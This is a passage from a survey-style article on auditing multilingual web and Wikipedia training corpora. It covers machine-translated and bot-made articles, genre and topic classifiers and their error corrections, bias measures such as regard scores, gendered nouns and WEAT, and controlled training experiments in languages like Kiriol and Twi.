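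The levels mainly reflect repetition, so an edition with 5,000 different articles could easily reach the first level even if all of them were bad machine translations. The script filter can't find untranslated English in a language that also uses Latin letters. It also can't distinguish template articles generated by a program from those a volunteer typed by hand. Tatariya and colleagues found that the levels roughly agreed with other signs of quality, such as article length and variety of vocabulary, although the fourth level was erratic.

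### Does removing it help a model?

Tatariya and colleagues tested whether the removed text had been useful by training two small models in each of 50 languages, one on the raw edition and one on the filtered edition. They tested both on sorting text by topic. In most languages, the two scores were within 5 points of each other, so the removed text had contributed little. Filtering raised the score by 12 points in Cebuano but lowered it by 12 points in Acehnese, a language of Indonesia with only 13,000 articles, more than half of which the filters had removed.

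As a control, the team trained a third set of models on the same number of articles as the filters had kept, but chosen at random. These models did worse than the ones trained on filtered text, especially in languages from the lower three levels. The filters had therefore kept better articles than random selection would have, but in Acehnese the loss of text seems to have outweighed the gain in quality.

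Acehnese did better in another test, in which the team further trained XLM-R, an existing multilingual model. The model scored 8 points higher with the filtered text than with the raw text. A model that has already learned from many languages presumably needs less text to learn a new one. In a third test, the team trained a model from scratch on the 100 largest editions. Filtering made little difference, and on one of two benchmarks it slightly lowered the scores in all but two languages.

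Repetitive text may help a small model that has very little else to learn from. But these benchmarks test whether a model can sort or understand text, so a model could do well on them and still write stilted Acehnese or be unable to answer questions about Aceh.

### Two users and 1.5 million articles

Wikipedia's records can list machine-translated articles as human work, as happened in the Egyptian Arabic edition. That edition has 1.62 million articles, about 400,000 more than the edition in standard Arabic. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) found that two registered users had created 95.6 percent of the Egyptian Arabic articles by filling simple templates with text from Google Translate. Because neither user had registered as a bot, the records credited every article in the edition to a human. In 2020, Wikipedia's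 global administrators revoked both users' administrator rights, partly because of this mass creation of articles.

The articles are short and repetitive. Fewer than half have at least 50 words, and those average 100 words, compared with 300 in standard Arabic. The repetition shows up in a count of the most common phrases of each length. In ordinary writing, even the most common phrase of 20 or 50 words appears very rarely, because people seldom repeat that many words exactly. In the Egyptian edition, the counts fell much more slowly as phrases got longer, because every article from the same template repeats the same long phrases. An auditor can make this count in any language without being able to read it.

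The team also built a classifier to identify the translated articles. It gave the classifier facts about 10,000 articles from before the mass translation and 10,000 from after it, such as each article's length and its number of edits and editors. Several versions reached 100 percent accuracy, but this overstates their ability, because the team had labeled the articles using rules about dates, edits and editors, and the classifier partly relearned those rules. The same rules left 570,000 of the 736,000 longer articles unlabeled. These are presumably the harder cases, and the accuracy figure doesn't cover them.

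Classifiers using only the text, with no information about edits, were right 89 to 99 percent of the time, which is better evidence that the articles really differ. Even this accuracy may partly reflect differences in subject matter. For example, a classifier could learn that articles on minor foreign footballers came later, without learning to recognize translations.

Alshahrani and colleagues object most strongly to the loss of Egyptians' own viewpoints. Egyptians could have used the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia to write about their country and experiences, but two people filled it with translations from English on their behalf. An auditor can't detect this from the number of articles. Counting distinct authors helps but isn't enough, because even a hundred authors may all be translating.

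### Swahili articles about religion and science

Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, tested whether automated articles distort a comparison between editions. The study covers 150 concepts, such as "pilgrimage", "censorship" and "DNA", in 20 languages. For each pair of languages, a program measured how far apart the opening sections of the two articles were in meaning. Chen then subtracted the average distance for 30 neutral concepts, including colors and chemical elements, in the same two languages:

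calibrated distance = distance for the concept − average distance for the neutral concepts

The subtraction matters because the program handles some pairs of languages much better than others. A positive result means two editions describe a concept more differently than they describe neutral ones. Religion averaged +0.034 and science −0.024. All three programs Chen tried ranked religion highest and science lowest, but religion was significantly above zero with only one.

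Chen checked 889 articles for signs of automation. He or she flagged an article if its author had used Wikipedia's built-in translation tool, if its creator's username ended in "bot", or if such accounts made up more than half of its recent editors. These criteria flagged 13.3 percent of all the articles and 41.5 percent (44 of 106) of those in Swahili. Excluding the flagged articles changed the religion result only from +0.034 to +0.032.

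That is reassuring for the comparison between languages but much less so for Swahili. The result is an average over 190 language pairs, and only 19 of those include Swahili. A change of 0.02 in the Swahili pairs would move the average by just 0.002, which is exactly the change Chen observed. The average for Swahili was +0.036, so more than half of it could have disappeared without any larger effect on the overall result. (In fact, the flagged articles of several languages contributed to the change.)

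The 41.5 percent isn't an estimate for the whole Swahili edition, because Chen chose concepts that have articles in many languages, which may especially attract translators. Some users of the translation tool also correct its output carefully. But the audit misses anyone who pastes text from Google Translate under an ordinary username, as the two users did on a huge scale in Egyptian Arabic.

### Greenlandic and Inuktitut

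In very small languages, there may be nobody to correct a bad translation. In September 2025, the Wikimedia movement's language committee decided to close Greenlandic Wikipedia, although Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers. According to the decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Translation programs had often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator had to find and delete. The committee closed the edition partly because it feared harm to the language.

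Inuktitut, a related language of northern Canada, still has an edition. Jacob Judah's article *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) reports an audit by the magazine, which estimated that more than two thirds of the Inuktitut articles longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the Swahili figure, because it counts articles that are only partly machine-translated and excludes the shortest ones.

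Closing an edition stops new nonsense from being added, but it doesn't remove the old articles from corpora that already contain them. The crawls behind FineWeb2, for example, ended more than a year before the committee's decision.

### The feared loop

Judah's "doom spiral" is a feedback loop. A translation program trained on little Greenlandic produces bad Greenlandic, someone publishes it, and a crawler collects it. Developers then train the next program on that text, and that program produces even worse Greenlandic.

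Studies have measured parts of this loop, mostly in different languages. The Egyptian Arabic and Greenlandic Wikipedias, among others, provide good evidence that people publish such text. The problem also extends beyond small editions and careless volunteers. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that Wikipedia editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding errors that the AI had added. The movement of such text from the web into a corpus is also well documented, at least for Yiddish in mC4. Some developers skip the web and deliberately translate training text, as in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), whose target languages include Swahili and Welsh.

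The evidence that machine-translated and bot-written text makes models worse is mixed. Removing repetitive articles helped in Cebuano, but in Acehnese it improved the results of one test and worsened those of the other. Alshahrani and colleagues cite their earlier finding that models trained on the Egyptian edition did worse than models trained on the standard Arabic one, but the standard Arabic edition has more than three times as much text and is in a different variety of Arabic. *MameLoshnLM* reports that general multilingual models often write Yiddish that is too close to German and reads like a translation, while a model trained further on a carefully chosen Yiddish corpus writes more naturally. That corpus also included 12,000 books, so better writing may have helped as much as the absence of bad translations.

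Nobody seems to have tracked the full cycle for a small language, in which models produce text in that language and later models are trained on it. Brooks and colleagues cite research showing that repeated training on AI output can severely damage a model in extreme cases, but that finding is about models in general and isn't specific to small languages.

A simple calculation shows why the missing measurement matters. Let *e* be the share of faulty sentences in the current training text, and *m* the share of the next corpus that machines write. People make faults at a rate *h*. A model trained on perfect text would make them at a rate *n*, and *g* is the extent to which a model also passes on the faults in its training text. The share of faulty sentences in the next corpus is then

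*e*′ = (1 − *m*)*h* + *m*(*n* + *ge*)

If *mg* is less than 1, this doesn't spiral forever but settles at

((1 − *m*)*h* + *mn*) / (1 − *mg*)

Suppose 1 percent of the sentences people write are faulty, and the model adds 10 percent of its own and passes on every fault it learned (*g* = 1). If machines write 30 percent of the corpus, the share of faulty sentences settles at about 5 percent. It settles at about 11 percent if machines write 50 percent of the corpus, and at about 41 percent if they write 80 percent. The loop is therefore much more dangerous for a language like Greenlandic, which has hardly any human writers online, than for one like Danish.

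Better translation programs would reduce *n*, and Thompson and colleagues note that the technology improved dramatically over the previous decade, but much of the older output is still online. Audits like the Yiddish one give a rough idea of *m*, but *g* determines whether bad text compounds or fades. To measure *g*, researchers would need to train translation systems on the same corpus with different amounts of known bad translation mixed in, then count the faults that reappear.

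## Measuring topics, genres and social groups with automatic classifiers

A corpus with no machine-translated pages could still consist entirely of football reports. Auditors can measure this kind of skew by using a classifier to label every document, even in languages that none of them can read. However, classifiers make mistakes, usually more often in languages missing from their training data.

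### From labelled pages to a labelled corpus

To build a genre classifier, people label a set of web pages by hand, and developers train an existing language model on them to assign each genre a probability. An auditor can then run the classifier on any page, record which genres reach a chosen probability threshold, and count the pages in each genre.

Researchers at the University of Turku built the genre classifier used for the HPLT corpora. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* explains that it sorts pages into 25 genres in nine main groups and is based on XLM-R, the multilingual model that Tatariya and colleagues trained further on Acehnese. The Turku team trained the classifier on pages in five languages. Its average F1 score is 77 percent in those languages and 66 percent in eleven others for which it had no training pages. It works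 in those eleven because XLM-R represents texts with similar content similarly across languages.

This only helps with the 100 languages that XLM-R covers. Oepen and colleagues labelled 104 languages by genre, while 1,320 FineWeb2 pairs consist mostly of Bible or Wikipedia text. Even if all 104 languages were among those pairs, more than 1,200 pairs would have no genre labels.

One workaround is to translate the text into English and use an English classifier. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) did this with 10,000 documents each from the Arabic, German and French parts of FineWeb2. The Arabic texts had more references to physical space than the others, but the paper doesn't test whether the translation program caused the difference. This workaround isn't available for languages without a good translation program.

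Genre is also hard for people to judge. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) notes that some pages have the features of several genres or of none, and that human labellers agree relatively poorly. In the English part of HPLT 2.0, with a threshold of 0.4, 23.6 percent of documents received several labels and 2.5 percent received none. Among documents with one label, informative description was the most common (27.1 percent of all documents), followed by narrative (18.1), persuasive text (10.8), discussion (6.5) and opinion (5.4). These shares depend on the threshold, so auditors should use the same one for every corpus they compare.

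Labelling all of HPLT 2.0 took about 37,000 hours of GPU time, not much less than the 43,000 hours the team used to train and test generative models. An auditor with less computing power can label a random sample. With 100,000 documents, the sampling error for a genre with a 10 percent share is about 0.2 percentage points, far smaller than the classifier's likely error.

### News and sales pages

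In HPLT 2.0, the most frequent detailed genre labels were narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles. In HPLT 3.0, they were news reports and product descriptions. Oepen and colleagues think the removal of repeated pages likely caused the change, which fits the fall in Wikipedia's share. But they also retrained the classifier between the two versions, which may account for part of the change. Running both versions of the classifier on the same documents would show whether it does.

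*CLASSLA-web* (Ljubešić and Kuzman, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison, because its corpora for seven South Slavic languages were all collected and labelled in the same way. News made up 28 percent of the Slovenian texts and promotional text 23 percent. In Bosnian, Montenegrin and Macedonian, about two thirds was news and only 5 to 8 percent was promotional. Countries with higher income per person had a smaller share of news (a correlation of −0.90) and a larger share of promotional text (0.94). Businesses in richer countries presumably put more advertising online, but the correlation covers only seven countries, and Ljubešić and Kuzman describe their explanation as very preliminary.

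Newer crawls from 2024 showed the same pattern. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that news made up more than 70 percent of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin corpora, but 30 to 40 percent of the Croatian and Slovenian ones. Forum posts made up 10 to 13 percent of the Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovenian texts, but less than 5 percent of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin texts. A model trained on the Macedonian corpus would therefore learn from a lot of journalism and very little ordinary conversation.

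Classifier errors can't explain a gap this large. If two thirds of the Slovenian texts were news, the classifier would have to miss more than half of the news to label only 28 percent as news, but its F1 score is 0.94 on Slovenian test pages. The score for Macedonian is 0.91.

Smaller differences are less reliable. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues also used a classifier to sort the news into 17 subjects. Sport was the most common subject in most of the languages, but politics came first in Bulgarian and in Montenegrin, where it made up 20 percent of the news. The classifier's F1 score was about 0.75 on a test set in Croatian, Slovenian, Catalan and Greek, so a narrow lead for politics in Montenegrin might come from classification errors. The team reported subjects only for news because it had not tested the classifier on other kinds of text.

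None of these labels measures viewpoint. An "opinion" label indicates that a text argues for something, but not what it argues for. A "politics" label applies to both a minister's speech and an attack on it.

### Arabic by subject

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, published a much broader breakdown by subject. They combined seven public Arabic corpora, including FineWeb2 and HPLT 2.0, into one called AraMix, which has 178 billion tokens after deduplication. They then ran a classifier from the chipmaker Nvidia that sorts documents into 26 categories, including these:

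| Category | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| People and society | 14.8% |
| News | 14.1% |
| Business and industrial | 10.7% |
| Sensitive subjects | 8.5% |
| Health | 5.4% |
| Sports | 4.6% |
| Law and government | 3.1% |
| Science | 1.1% |
| Adult | 0.8% |
| Online communities | 0.4% |

Alrashed and Orabona say science is underrepresented and call this a known limitation of web text. But they don't give a reference share, so the table can't show how far the Arabic web differs from the English web or from what Arabic speakers read. The 1.1 percent amounts to two billion tokens, probably more than all the Amharic text in FineWeb2.

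The list of categories has no entry for religion, and religious text is evidently spread over several categories, so its share can't be calculated from the table. The researchers attribute the high share of "sensitive subjects" to religious and political text, but their example of "people and society" is a report about a new dome for a mosque in the Russian city of Ufa, quoting the head of the regional Muslim administration.

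"News" causes a similar problem because it is a genre rather than a subject. The researchers' example of "science" is an article about the discovery of a 3.8-million-year-old skull in Ethiopia, which could equally be labelled "news". The classifier may have put some of the missing science text under "news".

The appendix with these figures gives no accuracy for the classifier on Arabic. That accuracy could matter more than anything else for a category as small as science.

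### Correcting a share for classifier errors

The correction for AI detectors from the previous section works for any category. Auditors often write it in terms of sensitivity, the share of documents in the category that the classifier recognizes, and specificity, the share of all other documents that it correctly leaves out:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

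In an invented example, a classifier labels 10 percent of the documents in each of two corpora as forum posts. In one language its sensitivity is 0.66 and its specificity 0.95, so the true share is 0.05 / 0.61, or about 8 percent. In the other, its sensitivity is 0.40 and its specificity 0.98, so the true share is 0.08 / 0.38, or about 21 percent. An audit that published only the observed shares would report them as equal, although the true share in the second corpus is more than twice that in the first.

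A classifier could plausibly have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a language outside its training data. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested a text-quality classifier on such languages. It could still separate better from worse text, but its scores were lower. With a fixed threshold, lower scores mean that fewer documents get the label, whether or not they deserve it. An auditor might then mistake the classifier's lower scores for a lack of good text in a small language.

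Classifier errors distort estimates for rare categories the most. If the Nvidia classifier had a sensitivity of 0.8 and wrongly labelled 1 percent of other Arabic text as science, the true share of science in AraMix would be about 0.1 percent. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and 0.2 percent of other text wrongly labelled, it would be 1.8 percent. These error rates are invented, but neither pair seems far-fetched.

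Published F1 scores can't be put into the formula. The Turku classifier's 66 percent is averaged over languages and pools all genres, so its sensitivity for forum posts in Urdu could be much higher or lower. Error rates can also differ between corpora in the same language. Suppose a classifier labels 20 percent of sermons as opinion pieces but only 2 percent of everything else. In a corpus with no opinion pieces, it would wrongly label about 3 percent of the texts as opinion if sermons made up 5 percent of the corpus, and about 13 percent if they made up 60 percent. A classifier tested on ordinary web pages may therefore do badly on the corpora that most need an audit.

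It is often easier to have a speaker check some of the labels. If 10 percent of documents have the forum label, and the speaker finds that 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest really are forum posts, the true share is

0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 5 = 12.5 percent

Ljubešić and Kuzman checked their labels in a similar way, with ten texts for each of eight genres in Slovenian, Croatian and Macedonian. Ten texts are enough to reveal a very inaccurate label but too few to correct a genre's estimated share. Even if all ten are labelled correctly, the label's true accuracy could be as low as 69 percent. Ljubešić and Kuzman also left out the 3 to 5 percent of texts for which the classifier was unsure, which are presumably the hardest to label.

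### How a corpus speaks of groups

A corpus may mention a group often but mostly in connection with crime. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* by running two classifiers on English text from Common Crawl. They searched sentences from more than three million documents for 97 keywords for groups defined by traits such as nationality, religion or disability.

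A keyword alone is unreliable, since "Asian" can describe visitors or cuisine, and "blind" in "blind date" does not refer to eyesight. The team therefore had Mixtral, a large language model, judge 1,000 sentences per keyword, and used its answers to train a smaller, faster classifier. The two models agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The people who labelled some of the sentences did not agree with each other much better.

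Another small classifier then labeled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative about the group, an attitude researchers call regard. Mixtral again provided the training labels. The classifier's F1 score was 0.91, but two versions of Mixtral had also checked the test labels, so the score measures agreement with Mixtral rather than with human judgment.

The team used the results to find words that are typical of negative sentences about a group. Let *p*(*w*|*a*) be the probability that word *w* occurs in a sentence about group *a*, and *p*(*r*|*w*,*a*) the share of sentences containing both that have regard *r*. The score is the smaller of two ratios:

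min( *p*(*w*|*a*) / average over groups, *p*(*r*|*w*,*a*) / average over the three kinds of regard )

Suppose a word occurs in 0.4 percent of sentences about one group and in 0.1 percent on average, a ratio of 4. If 60 percent of the sentences about that group that contain the word are negative, the second ratio is 1.8, because the shares of the three kinds of regard always average a third. The score is the smaller of the two ratios, 1.8, so a word has to be both unusually common and unusually negative to score highly.

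With the frequency ratio alone, the top words for "Arab" were mostly names such as "Palestinian" and "Israeli". Adding regard gave a much more useful description of the stereotype, with "terrorist" at the top of the negative list and "generosity" high on the positive one.

However, a high overall share of negative sentences about a group may not indicate prejudice against it. Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share, at over 20 percent, and typical words included "supremacist" and "racists". Much of this is presumably text about racism, not prejudice against white people. Udagawa and colleagues also tried removing negative sentences until they made up at most 1 percent for every group. This reduced the probability of "supremacist" in a sentence about white people to 19 percent of its earlier level. But one example they give of a sentence to remove reports that three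 white men made racist comments while assaulting someone. Removing such reports would make a corpus more polite but less informative about racism. Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on the balanced text to see whether it helped.

The method would need substantial changes for a small language. Somebody would have to choose the groups again, since a list made for American English doesn't include castes or clans. The search would also have to cover different word forms. In Swahili, an Arab is "Mwarabu", several are "Waarabu", and the language is "Kiarabu". These prefixes make it easier to tell people from languages, but a program that searches for only one form would miss most mentions. The hardest part would be finding a language model that can judge the tone of a sentence in a language like Zarma well enough to train the classifiers.

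### Gendered nouns in 55 languages

*The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) counts words, which is simpler than classifying sentences. Its word list started with about ten English nouns for each of three classes: feminine ("mother"), masculine ("father") and unspecified ("parent"). Native speakers translated the list into the other languages. A program counts the matches in a text and divides that count by the total number of words.

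In 100,000 Common Crawl documents per language, masculine nouns made up 0.26 percent of words on average and feminine nouns 0.21 percent. In English the two were almost equal. Muller and colleagues warn against comparing languages in this way, so the English result is not good evidence that the English web is fairer to women than most.

The paper's own results for FLORES show how misleading such a comparison can be. FLORES contains the same sentences in every language, so every language version mentions the same people. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and text lengths in the paper.

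| Language | Feminine nouns | Masculine nouns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 28 | 15 |
| Hungarian | 8 | 50 |
| Maltese | 166 | 45 |
| Mongolian | 60 | 191 |

English has nearly twice as many feminine nouns as masculine ones, while Hungarian, which has no grammatical gender, has six times as many masculine nouns as feminine ones. The differences must come from the languages, the translators or the word lists.

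The language, the translation and the program's word matching can all make a text look more masculine than it is. The Spanish "padres" means both "fathers" and "parents", so a text about parents looks masculine. Lithuanian has no single word for "siblings" and uses "brothers and sisters" instead. An English headline about a 13-year-old bitten by a shark becomes a headline about a boy in Spanish, because the translator chose "niño". In Vietnamese, "ba" means both "father" and "three", so the program counts a father in phrases like "three years ago". In languages that build long words from many parts, the program can instead miss words it should count. The Estonian list has seven times as many forms as the average, since every case has its own ending, and in Zulu the program may miss many forms.

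The counts are more useful for comparing texts within one language, where most of these quirks stay the same. For example, Lithuanian news leaned masculine, while Lithuanian web text leaned feminine. An auditor could run the same word list on a corpus before and after filtering to see whether the filter removes more text about women than about men. But a speaker of the language should first read some of the matches to find any word like "ba".

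### Where the people and places are

A Swahili corpus can have little to do with East Africa. *AtlasNLP* (2026) makes this point about datasets in general, because their labels usually name a language but not the countries they cover. The amount of text from a country is also a poor guide to its population. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (Dunn and Adams, 2020) found a correlation of only 0.49 between the two for web pages and 0.60 for social media.

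*Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) examines what a text mentions instead of where it was published. Its program finds the names of people, places and organizations and links each to its entry in Wikidata, a free database related to Wikipedia. It then looks up the countries linked to that entry. Albert Einstein counts for both Germany and the United States because he was born in Ulm and died in Princeton. The share of names linked to countries where people speak the text's language measures how local the text is.

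In a Swahili dataset of news sentences, only about 17 percent of names were from Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Rwanda. In a comparable dataset in Dholuo, a language of Kenya, more than 80 percent were Kenyan. In a set of questions people had typed into Google in English, 80 percent of names were from English-speaking countries.

Faisal and colleagues also tested what predicts how often a country appears in four collections of questions. The size of its economy alone explained 51 to 56 percent of the variation, compared with 27 to 40 percent for its population. Rich countries were overrepresented, though the team concedes that this may reflect a real interest in powerful countries among people everywhere.

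These are small datasets for training and testing particular tools, so the 17 percent isn't an estimate for Swahili web text. Applying the method to a pretraining corpus would require finding names in billions of words, which has become easier since 2021. *FiNERweb* (2025), for instance, provides about 2,500 documents with labelled names for each of many languages, including Amharic, Breton and Central Kurdish.

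Linking the names is harder, because a district councillor in Tanzania is much less likely to have a Wikidata entry than a French minister. The program can't count names without an entry, so the text will look more foreign than it is. If *t* is the true share of local names, and the program links a share *u* of local names and *v* of foreign ones, the measured share is

*tu* / (*tu* + (1 − *t*)*v*)

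If the program were three times as likely to link a foreign name as a local one, a measured local share of 17 percent would correspond to a true share of 38 percent. Faisal and colleagues suspect an error in this direction but don't estimate its size. They also tested linking names without first marking where they were in the sentence. For African languages, agreement with the standard method was below 40 percent, but the measured share of local names for Swahili only changed from 15.3 to 16.9 percent. This suggests that the measure can be reliable despite many individual mistakes, but not if the database lacks most local names.

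Countries are also too coarse a unit for many small languages. A Basque corpus about Madrid and Paris would get a perfect score, since people speak Basque in both Spain and France. An auditor would have to use regions or towns instead. Even then, the auditor would learn only which places a text mentions, so an article about Dakar in a Parisian newspaper would count as Senegalese.

### Associations between words

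Some biases don't appear in counts of names or nouns. For example, a corpus may mention men and women equally often but write about men at work and women at home. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to measure such patterns. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs calculate it from the words that appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

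The test uses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as male and female terms, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as career and family terms. Cosine similarity (cos) measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Each target word *w* gets a score for how much closer it is to *A* than to *B*:

*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

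The effect size, as *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) defines it, is

*d* = (average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all target words

Suppose two male words score 0.10 and 0.06, and two female words score 0.02 and −0.02. The averages are 0.08 and 0, the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.045, and *d* is about 1.8, which is normally considered very large. But *d* would be the same if all four scores were ten times smaller, because it measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how strong the association is. To check for chance, the auditor divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the effect is larger than the original one. Four words allow only six divisions, so a real test needs longer lists.

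*Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) translated the test from English into six other languages, and *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) extended it to 24, including Urdu and Kurdish. Results for Urdu and Kurdish were often strongly negative, meaning the reverse of the expected association, but some were weakly positive. For several languages, the direction depended on the method used to produce the embeddings. A single effect size for Kurdish is therefore weak evidence about Kurdish text, because a different method could reverse the result.

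Word-embedding tests for bias can go wrong in several ways outside English. Where nouns have grammatical gender, a feminine noun appears near feminine adjectives and articles, so its embedding may be closer to "woman" even without any stereotype. Some of the original tests use lists of American first names, which are useless in Wolof. Translated lists may also miss local prejudices. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, created new lists of about 18 to 20 words per set, covering caste and region as well as gender, religion and race. It used them to test its artificial Hindi text before anyone trained a model on it.

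An auditor must also check that the embeddings come from the corpus being audited. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) reports almost identical effect sizes for gender in Hindi (0.93) and English (0.94), but both come from the same ready-made multilingual model. They are therefore measurements of that model and provide little evidence about any particular Hindi corpus.

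Training new embeddings requires far more text than many languages have. A word that occurs once in 100,000 words would appear about 280,000 times in the Danish part of FineWeb2 but only four times in the Nuer corpus of HPLT 2.0. An embedding based on four sentences mostly reflects what those sentences are about. Even with enough text, an effect size may be an artifact of how the embeddings are distributed, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns. An auditor can at least test whether the result is stable. To do this, the auditor draws random documents from the corpus, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, then trains new embeddings on it and measures the effect size, repeating the process 20 or more times. If the effect size changes sign between runs, the corpus is too small for the test.

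## Training models on different text to see what changes

A model trained on a corpus full of scripture or football reports may not be skewed in the same way as the corpus. To find out whether it is, researchers train two models of the same size and design, using the same procedure but different text, and give both the same test. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the text must be the cause, because nothing else was different.

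Comparing existing models or languages can't show that training text caused a difference in performance. Kreutzer and colleagues found better translation in languages with more good sentences, but those languages may also have been easier to translate. Separating the two explanations requires training models that differ only in their text.

Training begins from random numbers, so two models trained on identical text will still get slightly different scores. Careful teams train each version several times and compare the gap between the average scores *A* and *B* with their standard errors:

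*z* = (*A* − *B*) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Researchers usually take a value above about 2 to mean that chance is an unlikely explanation, though the threshold should be higher with only a few runs.

Researchers also have to control for the amount of text. If they add 10,000 forum posts to a corpus and the model improves, the cause could be the kind of text or the amount added. This is why Tatariya and colleagues also trained models on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles.

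### Scripture and everyday Kiriol

Over 90 percent of people in Guinea-Bissau speak Guinea-Bissau Creole, or Kiriol, but almost all digital text in Kiriol is religious. Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) collected 38,578 Kiriol sentences with English and Portuguese translations for *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*. Of these, 77 percent were Bible verses and 18 percent came from *The Watchtower*, the magazine of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Another 1,603 came from a dictionary and covered everyday matters, such as "My grandfather suffered a heart attack."

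The team trained small translation systems from scratch and tested them on 1,000 of the dictionary sentences. It trained each system five times in each of four directions, to and from English and Portuguese. The table gives average BLEU scores, calculated from the paper's results.

| Training text | Bible verses | *Watchtower* | Everyday sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 21.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Bible and *Watchtower* | 20.6 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
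| The same, plus 300 dictionary sentences | 21.4 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| The same, plus 600 dictionary sentences | 20.8 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| The same, with the 600 repeated five times | 20.0 | 8.2 | 10.9 |

The 600 sentences made up less than 2 percent of the training text but more than doubled the score on everyday sentences, so the extra quantity can't explain the improvement. Adding a list of 1,983 single words hardly helped (4.9). The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance for translation from Kiriol into English, where *z* is about 10. For Portuguese into Kiriol, *z* is only about 2 because the five runs varied so much.

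However, the added sentences came from the same dictionary as the test sentences, so the systems may have learned to imitate short teaching examples and might do no better on text messages. A native speaker rated 25 translations in each direction from the systems with and without the 600 sentences, and gave both sets very similar ratings. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both were still too poor for a person to notice the improvement.

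Scripture's sentence length can also be a problem, along with its subject matter. Systems the team trained on only the shorter half of the Bible and *Watchtower* sentences averaged 3.3 on everyday sentences, compared with 1.2 for those trained on the longer half. Both halves were religious, but most of the test sentences were short.

### A thousand sentences against 25,000 verses

There was too little everyday Kiriol text to train a system on that alone. Khiu, Toossi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages*, analysed experiments that provide the missing comparison for five South Asian languages. An earlier team had trained mBART, an existing multilingual model, to translate from English using either Bible verses or secular text (government documents for Sinhala and Tamil, news for the other three). The table shows scores on the encyclopedia-style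 sentences in FLORES, measured with a variant of BLEU.

| Language | 25,000 Bible verses | 1,000 secular sentences | 25,000 secular sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 4.2 | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Hindi | 2.8 | 6.6 | 17.0 |
| Kannada | 2.2 | 2.2 | 14.2 |
| Sinhala | 1.9 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Tamil | 2.0 | 2.6 | 9.0 |

In every language, a thousand secular sentences were at least as useful as 25,000 verses. The result was reversed on a test made of Bible verses, where the Tamil model trained on 25,000 verses scored 31.4 and the one trained on government documents scored 1.3. The model had clearly learned something from the verses, but little of it helped with other kinds of text.

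Khiu and colleagues measured how far the training text differed from the test text using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It can be calculated from word frequencies. If *p* is a word's share of the training text, *q* its share of the test text and *m* the average of the two, then

*JSD* = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The result is 0 if every word is equally frequent in both texts and 1 if the texts share no words. It had a correlation of −0.92 with the translation score, compared with 0.25 for the amount of training text.

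Quantity still matters. Most of the tests either matched the training text closely or hardly at all, which favours a measure of similarity. When the texts matched, quantity made a big difference. On Sinhala government documents, the score rose from 21.7 with 1,000 training sentences to 49.5 with 50,000.

An auditor could calculate the divergence between a corpus and a sample of users' questions before anyone trains a model. But a low divergence isn't evidence that the corpus balances opposing views, because a ministry's press release about a dam and a critic's reply may use nearly the same words.

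### Adam and Satan in Twi

Translation scores don't measure whether a model produces religious content when the prompt isn't about religion. In the best-known example of this behavior, from Ghana, Azunre, Osei and colleagues (2021) took a multilingual model that fills in missing words and trained it further on Twi text from JW300, the dataset from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. In *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi*, they report that when they gave the model a sentence meaning "This presented a difficult problem for ___", its five most likely completions were "me", "Adam", "him", "the house" and "Satan".

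Lignos and colleagues cited this Twi model in 2022, but the original evidence is thinner than their summary suggests. Azunre and colleagues show only two prompts, and for the other one ("This situation made my father ___") none of the top five completions was a biblical name. They also did not train a second model on secular Twi. They attribute the bias "at least partly" to the training text, which is plausible, but two prompts and one model are only anecdotal evidence.

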